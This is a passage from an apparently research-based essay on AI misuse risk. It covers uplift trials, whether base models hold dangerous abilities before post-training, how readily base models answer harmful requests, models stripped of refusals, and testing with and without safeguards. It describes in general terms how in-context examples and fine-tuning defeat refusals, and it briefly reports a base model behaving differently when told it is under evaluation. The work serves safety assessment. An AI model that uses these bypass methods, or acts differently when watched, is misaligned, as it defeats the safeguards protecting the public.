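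Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations of this kind. Six reported no significant effect, but some had as few as eight people in each group and could easily have missed a real one. Because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out its protocol on volunteers, concludes instead that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. Knowing how novices react to errors, for example, might suggest which instructions a model should withhold. That would help someone designing safeguards, but a company deciding whether to release a model still needs some estimate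 of the effect's size.

Trials with people are also slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on five laboratory tasks, which took 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues admit that models change faster than researchers can repeat such trials. They propose using earlier trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, estimating each new model's uplift from its scores, and running human trials again when the estimate passes a threshold. Under this proposal, developers would still rely on benchmarks most of the time.

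*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, shows a further limit of measuring only human uplift. Novices with language models beat novices without them on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. Yet the models working alone frequently did better than the novices using them, so a trial that measured only people would have understated what the models could do. As AI agents take over more of the work, the user's own improvement may matter less than what an agent can finish after a single instruction. It is therefore essential to test models alone as well as to measure human uplift.

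The same design could test what the view implies for base models. Researchers could give one group a base model, another its helpful-only version and a third a search engine. If the first two groups did about equally well, most of the usable hazard would already be present when pretraining ends. If the base-model group did no better than the search-engine group while the helpful-only group did much better, post-training would have supplied most of what made the model useful.

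## Is the dangerous ability already there before fine-tuning?

METR's argument applies to base models only if pretraining alone gives a model the dangerous ability, and researchers disagree about how much of that ability comes from pretraining. One hypothesis is that post-training mostly brings out what a model has already learned. A base model would then have nearly all the finished product's abilities, but they would be harder to use until a thief gave the model a little more training. The other hypothesis is that post-training adds important abilities, in which case the thief would have to repeat a long and expensive part of the developer's work. The answer also matters to Narayanan and Kapoor, because a test at the end of pretraining can give the early warning they want only if new offensive abilities are present by then.

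The answer may differ for knowledge, reasoning and long tasks that use tools, and researchers have mostly studied these separately. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "base model" loosely. If the starting model already had post-training, the study measures only what the last stage adds, which may be much less than all of the post-training adds.

### Knowledge

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the version trained with human feedback on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the trained version 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed what the model could do. The differences were larger on some individual exams. The trained version did better on a chemistry olympiad paper (63.3% against 51.7%) and worse on art history (66.2% against 72.5%). Multiple choice suits a base model,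 which only has to predict the right letter. OpenAI wrote that it could not easily compare the two on questions with written answers, because its method probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

Two months later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the first hypothesis its best-known form in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight Llama base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the model's replies to 300 new prompts as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and Google Bard's in 58%.

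The study tested style better than expertise, because the prompts came from a Reddit forum and the researchers themselves, and the judges chose the reply they preferred. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used standard benchmarks with objective answers. Scores in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, along a power law like those seen in pretraining. If a thousand examples had been enough to expose everything the base model could do, the scores should have levelled off early. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that suitable post-training made models better at using new knowledge, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the shallow part of what alignment teaches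 and gave only that part to base models. This made them safe and polite, which fits with how easily people remove trained refusals, but they still fell short of the aligned models in grade-school mathematics and truthfulness.

Part of this quarrel was about words, since nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ. The complexity of the task given the model, written C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score using the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and all of these count towards its length. The information that the model holds about the task is then

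I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

where C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that manages without the model. No one can compute these lengths exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit.

For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program, about the size of one photograph, was enough to get strong performance from a model with billions of weights. A comparison of the same models before training, after pretraining and after post-training showed that strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but could require programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training cut the required size by several orders of magnitude. Both camps were therefore partly right, since pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it far easier to get. However, the measure leaves out the work of finding the program,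 which can be hard even when the program is short.

The most direct evidence on facts comes from *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions directly, without reasoning first. They removed from the test every fact that appeared in the training questions, so any gain had to come from facts the models had already stored. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 46%, and a 72-billion-weight Qwen model from 35% to 50%. Before this training, the models could usually produce the same facts if given 256 tries. Training fixed about 84% of the model's mistakes on questions where the right answer had appeared in at least 65 of 128 earlier tries, but only 6–13% where it had never appeared.

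These models already had instruction training, so even a finished chatbot may have stored much that it does not reliably recall. No training method helped on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that the models almost never got right. A developer or a thief can improve recall of what is in the weights, but would have to supply missing facts from elsewhere.

The first hypothesis has good support for knowledge. Most facts that a finished model can give were already in the base model, and post-training mainly makes access to them reliable. This is also why leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data might work as a safeguard.

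### Reasoning

The dispute over reasoning turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance of getting at least one right answer in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Whether a base model can solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. Suppose it has a 2% chance of solving a maths problem on each try. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A fine-tuned model that solves the same problem half the time needs only three tries to do as well.

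The 87% helps only someone who can tell which answer is right. The person with the base model has a hundred answers, of which about two are correct. Those are easy to find with an answer key or a program that checks proofs, but nearly useless without some such check. Computer code is easier to check, since people can run it to see whether it works. A novice with a hundred conflicting laboratory protocols could not find the good one without trying them, and might not recognise it even then.

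Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the limits of what models can do using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. They noted that it does not measure practical usefulness. For mathematics, they compared true base models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, with versions that had gone straight into reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct final answer. The trained models did far better on one try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. The results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model show this pattern over a longer training run. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 contains easier ones.

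| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read the working behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. In grade-school mathematics, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but gradually makes it lose some of the rarer ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger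 model's worked answers, did extend what the model could solve. Their tests on code and images showed the same trends but started from models that had already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results are directly about base models.

The training method helps explain the limit. The program draws a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer in the group is wrong, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This is most likely to happen with the hardest problems, which would extend the model's abilities most.

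The main reply in 2025 was a paper by Liu and colleagues on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argued that a model can gain abilities its starting model lacked if training runs much longer and includes measures to keep its answers varied. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the published ProRL models with their starting model question by question, with thousands of tries on many questions. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Both solved another 2,388.

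ProRL could still produce very large gains on a single try. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle it raised the success rate from 12% to 96%, though the models before and after training both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. In three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead however many tries Wu and colleagues allowed, so Liu and colleagues were right that expansion happens, but it was much rarer than loss. These results are also hard to apply to base models, because ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-weight model that had already learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Yue and colleagues had found that this sort of training does add some ability, so the two papers disagreed partly because they had different starting points.

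Most results from 2026 favour the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing ability, at least in mathematics:

- Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The untrained model solved every one of them within 64 tries. In another small model, much of the early gain came from putting answers in the format the grader expected, although a longer run raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when format did not count.
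- Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting points and split each gain into finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems the starting model had got wrong eight times out of eight. The last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. All 20 had started from models that already reasoned at length.
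- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, worked with a true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They let the base model write its own answers and overruled it only where the trained model's first choice of token was different, which was about 4% of the time. The score reached 18.4%.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered about a third of the gain from training. The rest came from later choices in the answer, which required the trained model. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce those choices, and a more sophisticated way of sampling from the base model alone brought no consistent gain on these problems. Someone with only the base model could have had the first third with almost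 no effort, but would have had to do some training to get the rest.

Two other results from 2026 suggest instead that further training can add new ability. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the pass@256 of five starting models by 0.5 points on average. When they first showed the models a few worked solutions from a teacher, for problems at or just beyond the edge of the models' ability, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school problems. This is weaker evidence of new ability, because 32 tries may be too few for the original checkpoints to catch up. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the question as unresolved.

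The published work supports only the claim that, in small models and on problems with checkable answers, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model would eventually have found. None of these reasoning studies tested a model with more than 32 billion weights, about a twelfth the size of the largest K2-Horizon model. Leading developers also train for much longer and mix in worked examples, conditions under which new ability did appear. For a person who cannot check a hundred answers, raising the success rate from 2% to 50% makes a useless tool useful, even if the base model could in principle have found the same solutions.

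### Long work with tools

Reliability matters even more when a model works as an agent. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. Training that only made the agent more reliable would look from the outside as if it had added a new ability. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, but they have to do that reliably too.

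In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) compared the average scores of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, on seven benchmarks with those of the finished versions their developers had post-trained. They prompted the base models both in the chat format used for finished models and in plain text with a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | Base, chat format | Base, with examples | Developers' finished versions |
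|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 8.5% | 22.6% | 36.2% |
| Grade-school maths | 20.4% | 45.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 29.2% |
| Short Python programs | 12.8% | 31.5% | 71.5% |
| Medical conversations | 9.5% | 19.1% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 70.2% |
| Calling a software tool correctly | 1.5% | 1.7% | 85.0% |

Giving the base models examples roughly doubled most of their scores, so a good part of the apparent gap came from difficulty with the format. On the science questions, the base models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing when tested in the chat format. Examples made almost no difference to tool calling, which requires writing a command with exactly the right arguments, so post-training seems to have supplied nearly all of that ability.

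However, this ability took little compute to add. The study mainly tested whether AI agents could do the post-training, with ten hours on one graphics processor for each model and benchmark. One agent brought Google's Gemma 3 4B base model to 89% on tool calls, compared with 67% for Google's own finished version. Making a base model good at everything was far harder than adding one narrow skill. Across all seven benchmarks, the best agent averaged only 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions. That gap has probably narrowed, because the agent used Claude Opus 4.6, which is some way behind the models of late 2026, and the best scores had more than doubled in the months before.

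Larger base models do better at real work. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can find and fix real bugs in open-source software. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested the base versions of two models on it, using software designed for base models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fixed 34.2% of the bugs as a base model and 49.4% after post-training, while MiMo-V2.5 went from 37.7% to 74.0%. The post-trained versions used different software, so the differences of 15 and 36 points are only a rough guide to what post-training added. The base models could already edit code and run tests, but they were poor at recovering from failure. After a failed test, they made a valid new edit about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for the post-trained versions.

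Another recent model needed surprisingly little training to catch up. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a 30-billion-weight base model that repaired 69% of the SWE-bench Verified faults after only what its developers call lightweight fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning used 6.33 billion tokens, over 8,000 times as much text as *LIMA* had used, so the result doesn't show that a thousand examples are enough. But that is still a small amount compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, and well within reach of a group that could afford to run a large model.

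The evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only reliability is different for tool use than for mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that in tool use, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of tries, whereas in mathematics it had shrunk. An agent's later choices depend on what its tools return, so an agent that cannot build on those results cannot always make up for it by starting over. Most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it retrieved; its choice of searches changed less. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead at every number of tries tested.

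In coding, though, many of the attempts that failed before reinforcement learning had nearly succeeded. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median failed run had already passed 86% of the tests that the repaired program needed to pass. Training also cut the median number of steps per task from 150 to 98. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a Qwen3 model's score on fault repair in several programming languages from about 32% to 42%. In both studies, "base" means the model before reinforcement learning, so they measure only the last stage of training.

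The claim that the base model already has the dangerous ability is least convincing for agents. Recent base models have the separate skills that agent tasks require and can sometimes complete those tasks, but post-training can double the success rate and seems to add some strategies that base models do not produce even over repeated attempts. The comparison is also changing, because mid-training now gives base models some of the abilities that used to come from post-training.

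### From harmless tests to dangerous abilities

Nearly all these tests used harmless tasks: school mathematics, trivia, puzzles and repairing ordinary software. CyberGym, in which an agent tries to reproduce known security flaws, came closest to testing a dangerous ability. The lightly fine-tuned model in *No Second Run* scored 38.9% on it, but without a score for the same model before fine-tuning, it is impossible to tell how much of that came from pretraining. None of the studies compared a base model with its finished version on virology or on attacks against live systems.

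Some of the findings probably carry over to dangerous abilities. The evidence on knowledge should apply fairly directly, because a model stores a fact about a virus in the same way as a fact about a film star, provided the developer left it in the training data. Finding security flaws also takes many of the skills needed to repair software. The results on reasoning are harder to extend, because they depend on answers that a program can check at once, and much of the work on a biological weapon can't be checked that way.

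Comparing a base model with its finished product may also understate how capable the base model could become. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk because they seldom test versions trained specifically for one dangerous task. The tool-calling result shows that narrow training can make a base model better at a single skill than its developer's own product. So a base model comes close to meeting METR's first condition when the danger lies in what it knows. To use it for a long attack, an intruder who took the weights would still need to train it further, though perhaps much less than the developer did.

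## How usable is a base model to someone who means harm?

A base model may contain dangerous information without being much help to a criminal who asks for it. It may repeat the question, add more questions, supply background, or answer in a form that is little use to the person asking. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes these failures and reports a prevalent assumption that such failures protected base models against misuse. The reasoning was that a model that follows instructions badly will also follow harmful ones badly.

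Developers have met the same problem in harmless use of base models. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, says that it is hard to judge a base model's quality by interacting with it, because it has not learned basic skills like answering questions. Lucie-7B's developers released two instruction-trained versions partly for that reason. If base models were always this unhelpful, a stolen one could have the dangerous abilities that worry METR and still give the thief little practical help.

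### The 2024 test

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on five base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama 2, plus Baichuan2 and InternLM. They used 240 harmful questions, 30 in each of eight categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on clarity, factual accuracy, depth, technical detail and relevance, which here meant how well the answer obeyed the malicious request. They averaged the five scores to get each model's risk level.

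When Wang and colleagues asked the five base models the questions plainly, average scores ranged from 2.24 to 3.13. When they put worked examples before the question, the averages rose to between 3.80 and 4.30. They also fine-tuned the chat versions of the same models for harm. These averaged 2.96 to 3.93, and each scored lower than its base model with worked examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that "almost anyone" could misuse a base model this way, without specialised knowledge or training.

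Their own results show that the average does not measure harm. They also gave the base models a standard set of examples meant to produce the behaviour of a safe, helpful assistant. The scores for Llama 2 70B show what happened:

| Llama 2 70B | Obeyed the harmful request | Average of all five scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base, asked plainly | 3.55 | 3.13 |
| Base, with examples of safe behaviour | 1.22 | 3.29 |
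| Base, with the study's worked examples | 4.22 | 4.20 |
| Chat version fine-tuned for harm | 3.14 | 3.70 |

With the safe examples, the model almost never did what the malicious user wanted, yet its average "risk" score was higher than with no examples. This is because a clear, accurate refusal scores high on clarity and accuracy, which raises the average. The safe examples made all five models less obedient and raised their average scores.

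The relevance score alone counts against the old assumption more directly than the averages do. The base models scored 3.05 to 3.93 on it when asked plainly and 4.22 to 4.44 with the worked examples. The examples made the models follow requests more closely, but they already followed them fairly well without examples. The comparison with the fine-tuned chat models is less reliable, because those models were asked plainly, without examples.

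A base model can comply with a harmful request without making the person much more able to cause harm. Technical detail, which probably matters most to someone attempting a difficult crime, was the lowest of the five scores for every base model given worked examples, and never exceeded 3.52. Llama 2 70B also scored slightly lower overall than the version with 7 billion weights, although a model ten times the size should contain a good deal more knowledge. This suggests that GPT-4's scores mostly reflected whether a text looked like a full answer. No specialists checked the answers, and nobody measured whether a person could do more with them than with a search engine. The models tested are also far less capable than those of 2026, so the study can't show how dangerous a current base model would be.

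In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their safety-trained versions, and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful. The base Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the base Gemma 7B to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the safety-trained versions. The harmful answers were not necessarily correct or useful, but poor instruction following did not keep the base models from answering.

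### Refusals without refusal training

Researchers found in September 2024 that base models often refuse harmful requests, although Wang and colleagues wrote that they "rarely reject" what users ask. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to three small base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the first Llama 7B, and counted the replies that began with a typical refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%.

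The models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT conversations in their training data. The first Llama allowed a partial check, because its developers had collected its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It still refused about half the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chatbot would. When the researchers artificially strengthened Llama's refusals, it often said that it did not understand the request or could not do it. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations.

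A base model may refuse a request because it is predicting what a certain kind of character would say. If the text so far shows somebody asking an assistant for something, a polite refusal is a plausible next line. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It identified a pattern of internal activity associated with behaving like an assistant in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Strengthening the same pattern in the base models tended to make them write as helpful human characters. The paper concluded that the chatbot's persona mainly builds on helpful and harmless human characters that the base model already knew from its training text.

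Such refusals depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a published collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused every request when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, although many of those refusals were again claims of inability. This makes refusals a weak protection, because the person running the model controls the prompt.

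A high refusal rate may also mean only that the model is incompetent. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in Hausa, a West African language, where the untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts. That model may already have had some post-training. A second model rated 96.2% of the refusals as low quality, and the untuned model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It could barely write Hausa, so it could not write anything harmful in it. This kind of safety disappears as soon as the model gets better at the language, and the same is probably true of a base model that "refuses" because it failed to follow the conversation.

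### Chatbot text in pretraining data

The September 2024 results started an argument about whether Qwen and Gemma were really base models. Critics suspected that the developers had given them some safety training before release. No one showed that they had, but there was good reason to think that the pretraining text was no longer just copied from the web. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to the model in the experiment, describes adding instruction data to pretraining and using earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Either practice could make refusals more common, the first by adding examples of well-behaved assistants and the second by removing examples of people helping with harmful requests.

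Chatbot text in the training data can't fully explain why base models refuse requests, because the first Llama refused without having been trained on any significant amount of ChatGPT's output. Such text seems to better explain why the newer refusals sound like a chatbot's.

It has since become difficult to find a large base model without such text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. The study used an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as a relatively "clean" example. Some developers add the material openly. Ettinger and colleagues list reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ among the mid-training data for Olmo 3. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* puts worked-out reasoning at 8% of the data in that stage and instruction data at 6%.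 Together they are only about 0.2% of all the text used to train the model, but they come near the end of training.

Even a small share of instruction data in pretraining can noticeably change how a base model performs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which developers finished pretraining one partly trained model in two ways. One branch was trained only on natural text, and the other on the same kinds of text with 7% instruction data added. The second branch scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with similar gains in mathematics and coding. The developers call it a "live question" whether instruction data belongs in pretraining at all, and they released a model of each kind.

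This material probably makes a base model better at recognising and answering requests, whether harmless or not. The Index results suggest that the gain in usefulness is real. But the material may also make refusals more common, as the earlier experiment with harmless mathematics suggested. Nobody has measured the net effect on how useful the model is to someone who means harm.

In January 2026 the American company Arcee AI released TrueBase, a base model with 398 billion weights that would make a better test. Arcee saved it after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before adding any instruction data. According to the model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, most base releases include instruction data or early stages of alignment, and this one is meant for people who want to study what a model learns from pretraining data alone. Still, TrueBase learned partly from text written by AI.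 VentureBeat reports that Arcee used more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity Large family, made by having AI rewrite web pages and articles in condensed form. This is different from training on chatbot conversations.

TrueBase also shows that a model can be quite usable without instruction data. Given five solved examples before each question, it answered 78% of the MMLU questions correctly, and it scored the same whether it wrote its answer or was graded on the option it rated most likely. On very hard graduate science questions it got about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. These are short, harmless exam questions, and Arcee warns that the model may behave in raw or unstable ways. Still, a base model of this size can clearly recognise what kind of answer is needed, and the assumption of 2024 would be a poor basis for treating it as safe.

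### Newer tests of base models

Few studies so far have directly tested how base models respond to harmful requests. The main ones from 2025 and 2026 used small models and measured different things.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) noted in *Safety Pretraining* that the usual safety tests are written for chatbots. They rewrote existing harmful requests as unfinished texts, to suit how base models work, and counted how often the continuation was harmful. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful prompts before and after post-training and counted the answers that opened with a refusal. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared Olmo 3 7B with its instruction-trained version on 20 requests, some of them harmless. They varied the wording and stated context and sampled repeatedly, collecting 840 answers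 from each model.

| Test | Measure | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, 1.7-billion-weight model | Harmful continuation or answer | 44% | Near zero |
| *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal | 21% | 98% |
| Burnat and Davidson, Olmo 3 7B | Refusal | 26–36% | 48–59% |
| Burnat and Davidson, Olmo 3 7B | Harmful help | 20–26% | 4–7% |

All three studies found a clear difference, but the sizes of those differences are not comparable. Maini and colleagues gave the base model unfinished texts and the finished model ordinary requests. Burnat and Davidson's percentages include harmless requests, which a good model should not refuse. Their study is the most informative about usability because they also counted what the base model did when it neither refused nor helped. Between 25% and 38% of its answers continued the prompt, for example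 by adding more instructions about how to reply, and another 17–18% were off topic. So when asked plainly, the base model gave harmful help at most about a quarter of the time, and around half of its output was useless.

Those figures are fragile. When a second grading model re-marked the Olmo answers, the two graders' agreement on the base model was barely better than chance (0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first grader had checked whether answers provided what the user wanted, while the second checked for any unsafe content. The base model also refused more often when the prompt said that the request came from a live user than when it said that the request was part of a safety evaluation. The instruction-trained version refused slightly more often when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. Burnat and Davidson tested only 20 requests and present the work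 as a pilot.

Rates of harmful continuation also vary widely between base models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used the unfinished texts that Maini and colleagues had published, but tested them on an ordinary base model that its own team had trained. This model produced harmful continuations in 9.89% of cases, less than a quarter of the earlier figure.

Other studies suggest that a base model's refusals are mostly not an early form of the ones in the finished product. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that post-training changed a model's stored facts and its internal representation of whether a statement is true only a little, but greatly changed the internal pattern behind refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a weak precursor in the base model, about twice as similar to the finished mechanism as expected by chance. The similarity did not grow over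 13 successive versions from late in pretraining. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an Olmo base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while all four versions from later stages refused nearly all of them.

A base model contains most of the finished model's factual knowledge, but it refuses only some harmful requests, and not reliably. Ai2 warns on the model card for its own base models that users can easily prompt them to produce harmful content.

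The three base models in the table had at most 8 billion weights, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of a base model close to the 2026 frontier. None of these studies involved people carrying out a task with a base model's help. The three-group trial suggested earlier would still be the best way to find out how much a base model helps.

### Base model, stripped model or product

Instead of a base model, a criminal could use a model stripped of its safety training or an ordinary product. The comparison below assumes that all three have similar underlying ability. In practice, the best products are more capable than any model people can download, and developers publish only some of their base models.

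| | Base model | Stripped model | Deployed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Moderate for short answers; high for agent work, which usually needs more training | Low once someone has removed the refusals and shared the result | Very low for requests the provider allows; often high for those it blocks |
| Reliability | Uneven: it may answer, refuse or wander off the subject | Close to that of the finished model | High for ordinary work; poor for plainly harmful requests |
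| Skill needed | Running a model, and knowing how base models behave | Running a model, or finding someone who hosts it | Almost none, unless the user has to get past safeguards |

A stripped model is the most convenient of the three for openly harmful requests. It still follows instructions and uses tools, and removing its refusals need not reduce its knowledge much. Bowen and colleagues found that models with their refusals trained away kept their scores on a multiple-choice test of dangerous subjects. A base model of the same ability takes more work to use and offers a criminal little that a stripped model doesn't. For harmful projects made up of innocent-looking requests, such as the phishing emails that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the deployed product is easier to use than either, although the provider may be monitoring its use.

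A base model also requires more skill when the task calls for further training, as a long attack by an AI agent usually would. Training a small model can be cheap, but Arcee says that fine-tuning TrueBase takes substantial computing power and expertise. A novice is unlikely to have either, but a state or a well-funded criminal group might.

A base model is therefore most attractive to someone who has those resources and cannot get a finished model of the same quality. A group that stole the weights of an unreleased model just after pretraining would be in that position. So would a group that downloaded a strong base model whose developer had kept the finished version private. Most other criminals would probably find a stripped model easier to use.

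## How much do a finished product's safeguards take away?

Safeguards usually make a deployed product harder to use for openly harmful purposes than an equally capable model without them. Testers have to evaluate the same model twice to measure the difference. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests the model without safeguards and shows what it could do for someone who bypassed them or never faced them. A post-mitigation evaluation shows what an ordinary user can get from the model with the safeguards in place.

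### Four cases

A chatbot that gives no useful answers about nerve agents may have little knowledge of chemistry, or it may have a lot and refuse to share it. A customer can't tell which, but someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals would gain far more from the more knowledgeable model. For this reason, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI want companies to publish test results both with and without safeguards. They distinguish four combinations of these results.

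| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What this implies for release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe both as an online product and as an open-weight model |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | May be safe online with restrictions; the developer should not publish the weights and must guard them against theft |
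| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Not ready for release in any form |

The form of release matters most when a model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it, since anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals. Bowen and colleagues would also hold back fine-tuning services for such a model until the developer has highly reliable safeguards, since customers could use fine-tuning to undo the refusals. A base model has no refusal training, so a developer deciding whether to publish one must rely mainly on the pre-mitigation result.

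Bowen and colleagues argue that a model's safeguards are worth testing even if the model can't do serious harm, because the test shows whether the developer's methods will be ready for a dangerous model. Some people instead think a developer can stop testing after making one convincing argument, either that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm or that its safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues accept that making a helpful-only version for testing creates its own security risk, which they would address by restricting who can use it. That risk is greater now than when they wrote in early 2025, because the versions companies make for testing today are much more capable.

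At that time, few companies reported both results. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, Anthropic reported only on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of V3.

### FAR.AI's own tests

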